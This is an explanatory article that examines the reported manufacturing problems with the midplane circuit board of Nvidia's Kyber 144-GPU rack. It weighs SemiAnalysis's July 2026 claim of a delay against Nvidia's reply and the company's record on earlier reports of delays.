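Kyber's compute and switch blades are parallel, so each compute blade has only one or two of the 12 switch blades directly behind it. The midplane has to carry the signals for all the others sideways. Placing the switch blades at right angles to the compute blades would avoid most of that wiring. Nvidia may use the word "orthogonal" only because the blades are at right angles to the midplane, as cards are in any backplane system.

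The word "backplane" is also confusing. heise online uses "NVLink backplane" for the unit that holds the switch chips behind the midplane. In its current Rubin rack, Nvidia uses "midplane" for a different part, a small circuit board inside each compute tray that connects the processors to the network cards.

The July 2026 Tom's Hardware article makes a more serious mistake when it says that the midplane "connects eight Oberon racks between the NVSwitches". The midplane sits inside a Kyber rack and connects only the blades in that rack. The eight Oberon racks belong to NVL576, a separate product that uses optical links between racks. Tom's Hardware seems to have confused the two products, which SemiAnalysis mentioned in consecutive sentences quoted by Wallstreetcn. The article's next paragraph correctly places the midplane between Kyber's compute trays and switch trays.

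### Would a cabled version need 20,000 cables?

Both articles also say that without a midplane, Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables. Neither names the analysts behind this figure, which is probably twice the true number.

Kyber has twice as many GPUs as the Rubin rack, with the same bandwidth each. Connecting all 144 with cables would take 72 pairs per GPU, or 10,368 pairs. Nvidia counts each pair as one cable, since the "5,000 copper cables" it advertises for the Rubin rack match that rack's 5,184 pairs, so Kyber would need about 10,000 cables.

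There are two possible explanations for the 20,000 figure. If each direction needed its own pair, as in Blackwell, the total would be 20,736. But Nvidia dropped that method with Rubin, and Patel and colleagues assume two-way pairs for Kyber as well. Their report also gives 20,736 as the most cable that the 288-GPU concept might need to join its two racks, and someone may have mistaken that figure for the 144-GPU rack's total.

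There may be similar confusion about the signalling speed. Both articles say the board has to handle signals in the 448-gigabit class, which could be the total for both directions. A 200-gigabit lane runs at about 224 gigabits a second each way, because it also carries overhead such as error correction. Sending 448 gigabits a second in one direction would be much harder, and SemiAnalysis says Nvidia has been unable to do it.

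Five thousand cables had already caused reliability problems in Blackwell racks, so there was a case for a board even without a higher cable count. A cabled Kyber rack would have 10,000 to fit, plug in and test. Wallstreetcn adds that it would weigh over 30% more and lose too much signal, though those estimates come from the same unnamed analysis.

Even with the midplane, every lane still runs through a flyover cable between a switch chip and its connector. With 72 chips and 144 lanes per chip, the rack has 10,368 cabled pairs, as many as a fully cabled Kyber would have. But these cables are shorter and stay inside the switch blades, so a factory can assemble and test them before the blades reach the rack.

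### What the board gains and what it risks

The midplanes replace four cartridges at the back of the Oberon rack. NVIDIA says the copper cables inside them total more than two miles, or about 60 centimetres per cable on average. The cables have to reach trays all the way up and down the rack.

Huang said in March that cabling "has its limits in terms of how far we could drive" the signal. The midplane helps by letting Nvidia put the GPUs closer together, even though its traces lose more signal per centimetre than cables do. In the 2025 prototype, the compute side of each midplane had 18 columns of connectors in four rows, according to ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge*. Cables behind that many connectors would need room to bend and pass one another, whereas traces need only more layers.

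Liquid cooling also increases the density. Blade servers have long had midplanes, but ServeTheHome notes that designers usually had to cut holes in them for airflow. Kyber needs no airflow, so Nvidia can fill the whole board with connectors and traces.

The board also fixes the position of every connection, so nobody has to route a cable harness or check that each cable goes to the right place. heise online reports that these fixed lines carry both power and data and should considerably shorten installation.

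The drawback is that thousands of tiny contacts have to line up at the same time. Lockwood counted 152 pins in each connector on the 2025 midplane, so the 72 connectors on one side of one board have 10,944 pins. Four midplanes with the same number on both sides would have more than 87,000. Lockwood saw cams on the board that help align the blades, but still worried about bent pins.

The 2026 design has two midplanes instead of four. Using SemiAnalysis' connector sizes and counting two contacts per pair, each midplane would have 11,520 contacts on the compute side and 10,944 on the switch side. The rack would have about 45,000 in total, roughly half the earlier figure. But each blade now has more to line up. A switch blade has to join 1,824 contacts at once across two separate midplanes, so the midplanes also have to be in line with each other.

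A broken trace or damaged contact in the midplane would be hard to fix, because replacing the board would mean removing all 18 compute blades in that canister and all 12 switch blades. The same switch blades serve the other canister, so its 72 GPUs would lose NVLink too, and the whole rack would be out of use until the repair was finished. However, the board has no chips or lasers to wear out, and losing a single pair would reduce one GPU's bandwidth by only 1/72.

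The same is true in the factory. If one cable in an Oberon cartridge fails a test, the manufacturer loses at most that cartridge, a quarter of the backplane. A Kyber midplane carries all 5,184 pairs for its canister in a single board, and a fault deep inside the finished board may be impossible to repair.

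## Why is the midplane hard to manufacture?

SemiAnalysis gave almost no technical explanation when it reported the delay in July 2026. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia's Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*, it wrote that the midplane "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint". The detailed specifications in the press come from unnamed trade analyses and stockbrokers' notes, and Nvidia has confirmed none of them. The reasons such a board would be hard to make are much better documented, because they apply to any large, thick circuit board that carries fast signals.

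### What the trade analyses describe

Tom's Hardware and Wallstreetcn give nearly the same description. The board has 78 layers, which the manufacturer makes by pressing together three boards of 26 layers each. Its traces are no more than 25 micrometres apart, about a third of the width of a human hair. Tom's Hardware adds that it measures nearly one square metre and that its impedance has to stay within 5% of the target. (Impedance is the ratio of voltage to current in a travelling signal. Wherever it changes, part of the signal bounces back.)

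For comparison, high-end server motherboards have 15 to 20 layers, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026). *High Speed PCB*, a roadmap from the electronics industry group iNEMI, lists up to 60 for backplanes and midplanes in 2023.

The 78-layer figure is older than the current design. Zhitong Finance's *Nvidia Confirms a New Wave in the PCB Industry Using M9 Materials* (2025) attributed it to industry news in October 2025, when the Kyber prototype still had four midplanes instead of two. In November 2026, SemiAnalysis gave Kyber's midplane 156 layers, compared with 84 for Kessel, a rack that SpaceX is developing for 72 Rubin GPUs, according to IT之家's *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化* (2026).

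Sources also disagree on the material. Circuit boards are made of laminate, a sheet of resin-soaked glass cloth with copper foil on its faces. The industry grades high-speed laminates as M7, M8, M9 and so on, with each grade absorbing less of the signal than the last. Most accounts say Kyber uses M9 with quartz cloth. But a June 2026 note from the brokerage GF Securities, reposted by 长庚星夜君 (2026), said that this combination had failed to meet the electrical requirements and that Nvidia had chosen PTFE, the plastic sold as Teflon. A week later, 车 (2026), in *PCB/CCL更新*, a note for the investment bank Jefferies, warned that the board might be delayed and said that M9, M10 and PTFE were all still in development. SemiAnalysis still listed M9 in November. The material was probably still undecided in June, a year before Nvidia planned to start selling the rack.

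### What the signal requires

Links in the 200-gigabit class normally use four voltage levels, so each symbol carries two bits. The most important frequencies extend up to half the symbol rate, or a quarter of the bit rate, according to RF Essentials. A lane running at 212 to 224 gigabits a second, including error correction, must therefore carry signals cleanly up to about 53 to 56 gigahertz.

The copper trace causes part of the signal loss, and the insulation around it causes the rest. At 53 gigahertz, current flows only in about the outer 0.3 micrometres of the copper, and this layer gets thinner as the frequency rises. Conductor loss, in decibels, therefore grows with the square root of the frequency. Loss in the insulation, called dielectric loss, grows faster, in direct proportion to the frequency. (Ten decibels of loss leave a tenth of the power.)

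GMT8 Press reports that the midplane's laminate has a target dielectric constant of 3.0, which determines how fast signals travel, and a target loss factor of 0.0007. Standard formulas then give a dielectric loss of about 3 decibels over half a metre at 53 gigahertz, compared with about 8 for a laminate with a loss factor of 0.002. A smooth trace 100 micrometres wide would add about 11 decibels of conductor loss with either laminate. GMT8 Press's figures warrant some caution because it also gives quartz cloth a dielectric constant of 2.2 to 2.3, while that of solid quartz glass is about 3.8.

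Rough copper adds to the conductor loss, so foil makers produce very smooth grades. But resin bonds less firmly to smooth copper, and iNEMI lists poor adhesion and layer separation among the risks. The foil is also hard to make. TrendForce's *Rubin's Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs* (2025) says moving to the grade used for Rubin lowers foil makers' yield by about 50%, which keeps supplies short.

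The glass cloth can also put the two halves of a differential pair out of step, because signals travel at slightly different speeds over the glass bundles and over the resin between them. If the dielectric constant along one trace differs from the other's by 0.2%, the two halves end up 2.9 picoseconds apart after half a metre, which is nearly a third of the 9.4 picoseconds that a symbol lasts. Quartz helps because its dielectric constant is closer to the resin's than ordinary glass's is.

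Losses like these led the industry away from long board traces. According to Connector Supplier, designers switched to cabled backplanes after finding that even short traces lost too much signal. Nvidia is trying to use a board again, with faster signals.

The 5% impedance tolerance is believable. iNEMI gives 8% for 2023 backplanes and 5% for 2026, and the board maker AtlasPCB says 5% to 7% is typical for backplanes, compared with 10% for slower boards. Kyber also needs a tight tolerance because each chip sends and receives over the same pair of wires. A 5% change in impedance reflects about 2.4% of the voltage. A signal that has lost 30 decibels arrives with about 3% of its original voltage, so an echo from close to the sending chip could be nearly as large as the signal that chip is receiving. Echoes from the midplane are weaker because they lose strength on the way out and back, but each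 chip still has to cancel them.

### From copper sheet to finished board

High-end backplanes take 30 to 40 fabrication steps, according to EE World's *The evolution of woven fiberoptic circuit boards and connectors*. The manufacturer begins with the inner layers, coating a copper-clad sheet with a light-sensitive film, exposing the trace pattern and dissolving the unprotected copper. The chemicals also dissolve some copper sideways under the film, so trace widths vary. An error of 5 micrometres changes the width of a 100-micrometre trace by 5% and its impedance by about 2.5%, which uses up half the tolerance. iNEMI names control of line width over long distances as a weakness of existing factories. A speck of dust can also break a trace or join two, and a larger sheet has more area for dust to land on. Inspectors check each layer by camera before the next step because nobody can reach it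 afterwards.

Next, the factory stacks the etched sheets with uncured resin between them and squeezes the stack in a hot press. The resin has to fill every gap without trapping air. 钛媒体's *交期最长20周，高端PCB正在卡住AI扩产* lists bubbles, separating layers and uneven thickness as the main dangers. On a wide panel, resin tends to flow out at the edges and leave the middle thicker, which makes the impedance vary across the board. PTFE makes this step harder because it is soft enough to shift under pressure and bonds poorly to other materials.

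Heat can also push the layers out of alignment. GMT8 Press gives a laminate expansion rate of 7 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a one-metre length grows by about 1.3 millimetres when it warms by 180 degrees. If the expansion rates of two layers differ by one millionth per degree, their lengths will differ by 0.18 millimetres, which puts them 0.09 millimetres out of line at each edge. For thick boards in 2026, iNEMI expects the copper pad around a hole to be 0.2 millimetres wider than the drill. The drill can therefore miss the centre of the pad by at most 0.1 millimetres, and the error at the edge takes up nearly all of that margin. On a board 30 centimetres wide, the same difference in expansion would put the edges out of line by less than 0.03 millimetres.

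The materials in the midplane expand at very different rates when heated. Copper expands by about 17 millionths of its length per degree, quartz by less than one and PTFE by more than 100. Manufacturers balance the expansion by making the stack symmetrical from top to bottom. If the copper is unevenly distributed, the board bends as it cools. A slight curve matters more on a midplane than on most boards, because more than a hundred rigid connectors have to sit squarely on its two faces.

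The factory then drills holes to connect the layers. AtlasPCB says a 60-layer board is 5 to 6 millimetres thick or more, so a 78-layer board would be about 6.5 to 8 millimetres thick. A hole drilled with a 0.2-millimetre bit would be more than 30 times as deep as it is wide. Such a thin bit bends and breaks easily. Quartz wears it down, and PTFE smears over the copper that the hole should expose, so the factory has to clean each hole with a treatment that suits both materials.

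To make the hole conduct, the factory deposits copper on its wall from a liquid bath. Fresh liquid doesn't easily reach the middle of a deep hole, so the copper is thinnest there. The board later expands and contracts in thickness as it heats and cools, which can crack the thin copper. iNEMI says manufacturers had mastered holes 20 times as deep as they are wide by 2023. It foresees a need for holes 40 times as deep as they are wide, but only in low volume at first, because they would require better drilling machines and specialised plating equipment.

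This is likely why the midplane is built from three boards. A 26-layer section is only about 2 millimetres thick, so its holes are roughly ten times as deep as they are wide, which is routine. The factory can drill, plate and test each section before pressing all three together. But every NVLink lane enters through one face of the midplane and leaves through the other, so the sections need electrical connections between them. The factory can drill some holes through the entire stack, which brings back the original difficulty, or join the sections with conductive paste. In both cases, the finished sections have to line up and survive another cycle of heat and pressure.

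### Why unused copper in a hole matters

A plated hole usually extends past the layer where the signal leaves it. The leftover length, called a stub, is a dead end. Part of the signal travels down it, bounces off the end and comes back. When the stub is a quarter of a wavelength long, the returning wave is exactly out of step with the signal and cancels much of it. This happens at the frequency

f = c / (4L√εr)

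where c is the speed of light, L is the length of the stub and εr is the dielectric constant. For a stub of 1 millimetre and a dielectric constant of 3.2, the result is about 42 gigahertz, right inside the range that a 200-gigabit lane needs. A 3-millimetre stub, from a hole that runs through a 6-millimetre board when the signal leaves halfway, would cancel the signal at 14 gigahertz.

Shortening the stub to 0.75 millimetres raises the resonance to 56 gigahertz. That still isn't enough, because the loss begins well below the resonance. At 0.25 millimetres the resonance is at 168 gigahertz, which leaves a comfortable margin.

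Manufacturers remove stubs by back-drilling, in which a slightly wider drill enters from the opposite face and cuts away the unused copper. If the drill stops too early, it leaves a stub, and if it goes too far, it cuts the connection. A 5% variation in the thickness of a 6.5-millimetre board is about 0.3 millimetres, which is longer than an acceptable stub, so the machine has to measure the local depth as it works. Drilling the three sections separately avoids some of this work, because a hole that ends inside one section can't have a stub in the next.

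At the end, probes check every connection for breaks and short circuits. This test can miss a stub or a poorly etched trace that conducts steady current but distorts a 53-gigahertz signal, so manufacturers also need high-frequency measurements, at least on samples. Faults deep in the board are hard to locate. According to All About Circuits, engineers often have to cut open a very thick board to find a fault, which destroys the board.

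### How small risks add up

Nobody has published a yield for the Kyber midplane, so this calculation uses invented defect rates to show how size affects yield. Suppose each 26-layer section has a 90% chance of being good. The chance that all three are good is 0.9³, or 73%, before counting any damage from the final pressing.

The signal holes are a separate risk. Each midplane has 5,184 signal pairs, and each of the two wires in a pair needs a hole at each end, for a total of 20,736 holes. If one hole in 100,000 is bad, about 81% of boards would have no bad holes. Including the risk from the sections lowers the share of boards without defects to 59%.

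| Chance that a hole is bad | Boards with no bad signal holes |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 13% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 98% |

The result depends far more on the quality of the holes than on the quality of the sections. A factory can also test the sections first, discard the bad 10% and press only good ones. But faults from the final pressing or drilling appear only after the sections are joined, so each faulty board wastes three good sections. A single dead pair might be tolerable, since one GPU would lose only a small part of its bandwidth, but Nvidia would have to decide to accept such boards.

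A 124-layer board from the Japanese manufacturer OKI offers a comparison. In Shaughnessy (2025), *OKI Launches 124-Layer Circuit Board Technology*, an OKI specialist put the board's initial yield at 60 to 70%. All About Circuits gives about 65%, compared with 85% for typical 108-layer boards. If each layer added the same small risk, a yield of 85% at 108 layers would fall only to 83% at 124. The actual drop is much larger, which suggests that manufacturers run into physical limits as boards get thicker. OKI's board uses Megtron 6, an older laminate, and is mainly for testing chips, which requires far fewer boards than Nvidia would need.

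Low midplane yield probably hurts Nvidia more by limiting how many racks it can ship each month than by adding cost. All About Circuits puts the materials for OKI's board at more than $4,800 per square metre. Even at ten times that price, a scrapped midplane would cost little compared with 144 GPUs. A board that can't meet the electrical requirements would stop shipments altogether.

### Which of the reported figures are doubtful?

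A spacing of 25 micrometres makes little sense for most of the board. GMT8 Press gives the same figure for the width of the traces, and says ordinary circuit boards use about 50 micrometres. By the same formula as before, a smooth trace 25 micrometres wide would lose about 33 decibels over half a metre at 53 gigahertz, three times as much as a 100-micrometre trace. RF Essentials gives 30 to 35 decibels as the allowance for an entire backplane link under an earlier standard. The narrow trace alone would use all of that, leaving nothing for the compute blade, two connectors and flyover cable that the signal must also cross. iNEMI expects backplane traces to get wider.

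The midplane also has room for lines wider than 25 micrometres. Half of each GPU's 72 pairs go to switch blades on the other side of the board, so 2,592 pairs cross its centre line. If half of the 78 layers carry signals and the rest are ground planes, about 66 pairs cross on each signal layer. Even if the board were only half a metre tall, each pair would have more than 7 millimetres of space. Traces have less space where they pass between rows of holes for the connector pins, and the 25-micrometre figure could refer to a detail there. It could also come from another product, because lines that fine are common on the small boards directly beneath chips.

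The press's signalling rate of 448 gigabits a second is also doubtful, and may be the total for both directions. If one direction ran at 448 with four signal levels, the board would have to carry signals cleanly up to 112 gigahertz. iNEMI doesn't expect data centres to need 448 gigabits until about 2032. 钛媒体 reports that WUS Printed Circuit, a leading Chinese manufacturer, was delivering small batches of products for 224 gigabits in late 2026 and had only begun preliminary research on 448. GF Securities gives another rate, "337G and above". The frequency calculations here use SemiAnalysis' rate of 200 gigabits each way, which matches the Rubin rack now on sale.

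Both layer counts are harder to judge. If 156 layers were packed as densely as those in OKI's 7.6-millimetre board, they would be 9.6 millimetres thick. OKI considers about 7.6 millimetres the limit for conventional equipment and says 130 layers is probably the most it can make. A single 156-layer midplane would exceed both of these estimated limits, and it would also be much larger than most such boards.

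SemiAnalysis may have added together the layers of Kyber's two midplanes, since 156 is exactly twice 78. Kessel supports this reading, because its board needs 84 layers to connect 72 GPUs, as many as one Kyber midplane connects. But Kessel's better laminate might allow it fewer layers than Kyber's, and Nvidia's change from four midplanes to two doubled the number of GPUs that each board has to connect, which could have doubled the layers. The area of nearly one square metre may also be a total for both boards. If Kyber is as wide as a standard rack, about 0.6 metres, a single midplane of that area would be more than 1.5 metres tall, and two of them wouldn't fit one above the other.

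Seventy-eight layers would be difficult but not unprecedented. TrendForce said in 2025 that some of the smaller boards in Rubin servers would use M9 with up to 104 layers. On that evidence, the main difficulty is combining so many layers with a large area, unfamiliar materials and a signal that leaves almost no room for error.

### Possible fixes and who is working on them

A better laminate would preserve more of the signal. Nvidia had begun testing one, M10, with board makers for the Rubin Ultra and Feynman midplanes, according to a March 2026 survey by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, which GMT8 Press' *Guo Mingxi* (2026) reports. If the tests stayed on schedule, Kuo expected mass production in the second half of 2027, when Nvidia also planned to launch Rubin Ultra. A Kyber rack that depended on M10 would therefore have had no slack in its schedule, and one failed round of tests could have pushed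 it into 2028. This makes SemiAnalysis' date plausible, but only if Nvidia needs M10.

Using M10 could also reduce the number of layers. With less loss in the insulation, designers can use somewhat narrower traces and fit more of them on each layer. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by IT之家, fewer layers make a board easier to manufacture but require a higher grade of material. The factory then has to learn to process that new material.

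Nvidia could instead reduce signal loss elsewhere on the route. Co-packaged copper, which Patel and colleagues describe as a fallback for the switch blades, would let the midplane lose slightly more signal, but the board would still need just as many holes and layers.

Replacing the board with cables would avoid the problem, but the rack would need about 10,000 of them. In its roadmap, iNEMI expected cabled backplanes to still be in development in 2026, although Nvidia already uses them in its 72-GPU racks. Jefferies expected in its note that a Kyber delay would benefit makers of copper cable.

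Several Chinese companies are developing the kind of board the Kyber midplane needs, but none has announced an order for it. Besides WUS, 钛媒体 names Shennan Circuits, which is building a factory for AI server boards, and Victory Giant, which says it can make boards of more than 100 layers. Victory Giant is also exploring copper-paste sintering for boards of more than 70 layers. This method connects finished sections electrically without drilling through the whole stack, so it would address one of the hardest steps in making a 78-layer midplane.

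These companies are short of capacity. Victory Giant said in November that its largest North American customer and its custom-chip customers together wanted slightly more in 2027 than it could produce. 钛媒体 also cites figures from the Global Electronics Association, a trade body, showing that orders for circuit boards rose 56.1% in a year while shipments rose only 13.3%. Boards with many layers take 16 to 20 weeks or longer to arrive, and the association doesn't expect the shortage to ease much until the middle of 2028. If prototypes took as long, Nvidia could try only about three designs a year. It can probably get prototypes faster, but a few failed attempts would still account for much of a 12-month delay.

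Kessel is the closest thing to a redesign made public since July. SpaceX plans to mount 18 compute trays and nine switch trays on either side of its 84-layer M10 board, which would replace the cables used in Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. 财联社's *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026) describes it as an attempt to keep the midplane but make it small enough to manufacture. SemiAnalysis calls it a "mini Kyber" and is not certain the changes will be enough. ServerNews points out that a defect in one layer can still ruin the whole board.

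On December 1, 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, its own 72-GPU rack without cables, developed with SpaceX for use on satellites from 2027. Despite the name, Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) explains that it is a version of the Rubin rack, not of the 144-GPU Kyber. Nvidia says it is a third the size of the ground version. If a circuit board replaces the cables there too, it would have shorter traces than Kyber's midplane and connect half as many GPUs as the full Kyber rack has. Nvidia would also need far fewer of these boards.

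## What did SemiAnalysis report, and how has Nvidia answered?

SemiAnalysis reported the delay in a thread of six posts on X. It published the first on July 5, 2026, when it was Sunday evening in the United States and Monday morning in Asia, and opened with "MASSIVE DELAY". Wallstreetcn went through the claims in detail and called the thread a *xiaozuowen* ("little essay"), Chinese market slang for an unverified post that can move share prices. It noted in its headline that SemiAnalysis had once again released its news before trading began.

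### Which claims SemiAnalysis stated as fact

| Subject | What SemiAnalysis claimed | Stated as |
|---|---|---|
| Kyber NVL144 | It is more than 12 months late and will arrive in 2028 | Fact |
| Cause | The midplane is still hard to manufacture | Fact |
| NVL72x2 (two Oberon racks back to back) | Nvidia cancelled it after cloud companies objected | Fact |
| Rubin Ultra with four dies | Nvidia cancelled it and kept a two-die version with about half the performance | Fact |
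| NVL576 (eight Oberon racks with optical links) | It will probably be late or ship only in small numbers | Likelihood |
| Competition | Nvidia has "no proven solution" for a larger Rubin Ultra domain, so AMD or Google could overtake it | Judgement |
| Sales | Nvidia will make up for the gap by selling many more Oberon racks | Forecast |

SemiAnalysis had reported the cancellation of the four-die chip the week before. Tom's Hardware attributes the cancellation to concern about whether Nvidia could manufacture the chip.

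SemiAnalysis presented the Kyber delay as having already happened, but in July 2026 a 2028 shipping date was still a prediction, because nobody could be sure when a board still in development would pass its tests. SemiAnalysis didn't specify whether it had learned that Nvidia had changed its own plans, heard from suppliers that they couldn't deliver in 2027, or worked out the new date itself. These would be very different kinds of evidence. It is also unclear whether 2028 refers to the first rack or to large numbers of them.

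SemiAnalysis reported a delay of more than 12 months. Nvidia planned to launch Rubin Ultra in the second half of 2027, so Kyber would arrive in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Feynman, the next GPU generation, is also due in 2028, so if SemiAnalysis is right, the rack could arrive at about the same time as the successor to the GPU it was designed for.

Many outlets, including CNBC, Tom's Hardware and The Next Web, carried the story within a day or two. They all relied on the same thread, so their coverage isn't additional evidence of a delay.

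### Nvidia's four-word reply

Nvidia did not comment at first, according to The Next Web. On the afternoon of July 6, a representative sent Tom's Hardware a single sentence: "Our roadmap is intact." Tom's Hardware asked follow-up questions but got no further details.

Nvidia did not mention Kyber or a date in its reply, so the reply's meaning depends on what the company counts as its roadmap. In March 2026, it had offered Rubin Ultra both in Kyber and in 72-GPU Oberon racks. If the roadmap includes every rack on its original date, the reply means that Kyber will ship in 2027 and SemiAnalysis is wrong. If the roadmap is only the yearly sequence of GPU generations, Nvidia can keep to it by selling Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks in 2027 and releasing Kyber in 2028.

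Tom's Hardware raises another possibility, that Nvidia had already changed its plans and was referring to the new version. In that case, Nvidia's statement and everything in the SemiAnalysis thread could both be true. Both sides could also claim to be right if Nvidia delivered a handful of Kyber racks in December 2027 and the rest a year later.

Some outlets read more into Nvidia's reply than it contained. Li (2026) wrote in the Digitimes article *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline* that Nvidia had denied the reports of a delay. *英伟达迅速否认Kyber延期传闻* (2026), on the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网), went further, concluding that Kyber would therefore still launch in the second half of 2027. It quoted nobody at Nvidia on that date, and the writer seems to have inferred it from the word "roadmap". A later Tom's Hardware article, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver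 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, was more careful and concluded that Nvidia had neither confirmed nor denied the report.

Nvidia's failure to mention Kyber is only weak evidence of a delay, because companies often refuse to discuss the schedules of unreleased products even when nothing is wrong. But Nvidia had good reason to settle the matter by stating that Kyber would ship in 2027, since large customers plan their data centres well ahead and a Kyber rack needs a different power supply from an Oberon rack.

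### What suppliers and analysts added

The industry's first reactions were calm. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026), a Digitimes article from July 7, cites supply-chain sources in Taiwan who thought the reported delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap, its market dominance or the global server supply chain.

These sources were judging how much a delay would matter, not whether there would be one. According to 东方财富网, a Taiwanese company that assembles Nvidia servers similarly argued that even if mass production of Kyber slipped, the next generation of chips and the existing supply chain would be unaffected. The company should have some idea of the schedule, because it has to reserve factory space and workers for a new rack, but it did not vouch for 2027 in the remarks 东方财富网 reported.

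Jordan Klein, a trading-desk analyst at the Japanese bank Mizuho, was more dismissive. He said investors had seen many stories about manufacturing problems delaying Nvidia's products, and called them attention-seeking and pure noise. He was arguing from how such stories usually turn out and offered no information about the midplane. His claim is also too sweeping, since one of the best-known earlier stories, about Blackwell, was correct.

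Nvidia's share price rose 0.37% on the Monday, which 东方财富网 took as support for Klein's view. But SemiAnalysis itself expected Nvidia to sell more Oberon racks in Kyber's place, so an investor could believe the thread and still keep the shares. Shares in Asian suppliers did fall, but analysts cited in The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* thought this was mostly profit-taking.

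None of these people showed any independent knowledge of the midplane. The companies that make the board and its laminate are in the best position to know about it. The closest thing to evidence from them is in the June notes from GF Securities and Jefferies, which appeared before the thread. Both notes support SemiAnalysis on the cause of the trouble, although all three firms may have been talking to the same few suppliers.

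### How far to trust each side

SemiAnalysis's business depends on knowing Nvidia's suppliers. Among other products, it sells a model of the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack's parts and power budget, which covers circuit boards, laminates, connectors and cooling parts. The firm had also studied this board closely for the March report by Patel and colleagues, which drew repeatedly on information from suppliers.

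SemiAnalysis also has a reason to write dramatically, because a thread that the whole industry discusses is good advertising for its paid research. A false alarm would harm SemiAnalysis by reducing its credibility with clients, though probably less than missing a promised launch would harm a company.

The Next Web reports that SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia's data centre computing revenue to be 20% above Wall Street's forecasts in the second half of the company's 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027. SemiAnalysis therefore doesn't appear to have been trying to disparage Nvidia.

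The bigger weakness is that SemiAnalysis publicly named no sources, and the thread's claims would need several kinds. A board maker would know that its own samples had failed, and a laminate supplier would know that Nvidia was still testing materials. Neither would necessarily know whether a competitor had done better or what launch date Nvidia had chosen. That information would have to come from Nvidia or from companies that receive its production forecasts, such as rack assemblers. Mainly cloud companies and Nvidia's sales staff would know about the objections to NVL72x2.

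For this reason, the claim that the midplane is hard to make is more credible than the claim that Kyber will arrive in 2028. The difficulty also fits what is known about similar boards. The date depends on how many more attempts Nvidia needs and how many faulty boards it is willing to discard, and suppliers have only partial information about both.

Nvidia knows more about Kyber's schedule than SemiAnalysis does, but it has a commercial interest in keeping customers and investors confident. Buyers who expect a long wait for Kyber might look at AMD's or Google's systems for 2027. But Nvidia is a listed company, and shareholders could sue over a statement it knew to be false, so "Our roadmap is intact" is probably true in some sense. The legal risk also gives Nvidia good reason to choose wording that would stay true under several different schedules.

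### How earlier reports of Nvidia delays turned out

TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) describes a similar dispute from August 2025. Fubon Research, part of a large Taiwanese banking group, reported that Nvidia was redesigning Rubin to compete with AMD's MI450. Nvidia had first sent the chip's design to the factory, a step called tape-out, in June. Fubon expected a second tape-out in late September or October, which would leave time to make only limited numbers of chips in 2026. Wccftech put the delay at about four to six months. Nvidia told Barron's and Seeking Alpha that the claims were false and that Rubin was on schedule.

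At the time, TrendForce expected Rubin to launch in the second half of 2026, and it did. Nvidia (2026) announced on May 31 that Rubin systems were ramping up to full production. Fubon was wrong about limited volumes. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports the platform's first sales figures, for the quarter that ended on October 25. The $20 billion is nearly a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue for that quarter and more than a third of the company's total revenue in the same quarter of 2025.

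It may also have been wrong about a delay, but that is harder to tell. "The second half of 2026" spans six months, so a chip planned for July could slip by four months and still arrive on time. Wccftech later relayed a report that Nvidia had changed Rubin's heat spreader, the metal lid that carries heat away from the dies, and that this had held up mass production. Nvidia may have fallen some months behind its internal schedule while keeping to its public one.

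The case is a poor guide to Kyber for two other reasons. It is evidence only about the reliability of Fubon's sources, and SemiAnalysis may have entirely different ones. Fubon was also writing about a new chip for an existing rack, whereas Kyber is a new rack that needs a board no supplier is known to have made in volume.

A report from a year earlier had the opposite outcome. In August 2024, The Information reported that design flaws would delay Blackwell by three months or more, citing two unnamed people who helped produce the chip and its server hardware (Wong, 2024, *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*). Nvidia refused to comment on rumours but said Blackwell was on track to ramp up in the second half of the year (Wccftech, *NVIDIA’s Double Whammy Sees Citi Cut Estimates After Purported AI Chip Delay*).

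The report of a Blackwell delay was right, and Nvidia's reassuring answer was also accurate. In November 2024, several analysts told Fortune (2024) that production problems had set Blackwell back by at least a quarter. That same month, Huang announced that production was "in full steam", which was consistent with the earlier promise about the second half of the year.

| Report | Nvidia's answer | What happened |
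|---|---|---|
| Blackwell is three months late or more (August 2024) | No comment on rumours; ramp on track for the second half of 2024 | At least a quarter late |
| Rubin is four to six months late (August 2025) | The claims are false; Rubin is on schedule | Launched in the planned half-year, in large volume |
| Vera Rubin is late (July 2026) | "Not true" | Shipped by November 2026 |
| Kyber is more than 12 months late (July 2026) | "Our roadmap is intact" | Not yet known |

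Nvidia's answer about Kyber is closest to its answer about Blackwell, when it offered general reassurance and avoided the specific claim. When it was confident about Rubin, it called the reports untrue. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on wording chosen by different people at different times and on three finished cases, which are far too few to establish how often reports of Nvidia delays are right. SemiAnalysis' own forecasting record would be a better test, but its most relevant forecast, made in June about 800-volt power, can't be checked until 2027 at the earliest.

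### What Nvidia has said about the schedule since July

At an event in Japan later in July, Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters that the reports of Vera Rubin delays were untrue and promised "giant amounts" of production. Those reports concerned the generation that was about to ship in Oberon racks. Tom's Hardware notes that Huang did not address Kyber and may not have been asked about it.

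On October 12, at the Open Compute Project summit in San Jose, where companies share hardware designs, Nvidia contributed designs for Vera Rubin racks and compute trays (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia tackles AI factory scaling bottlenecks with open rack designs*). A year earlier, it had used an October industry event to promote Kyber. Nvidia would probably have contributed the Vera Rubin designs whether or not Kyber is late, since manufacturers were just starting to build those racks in large numbers.

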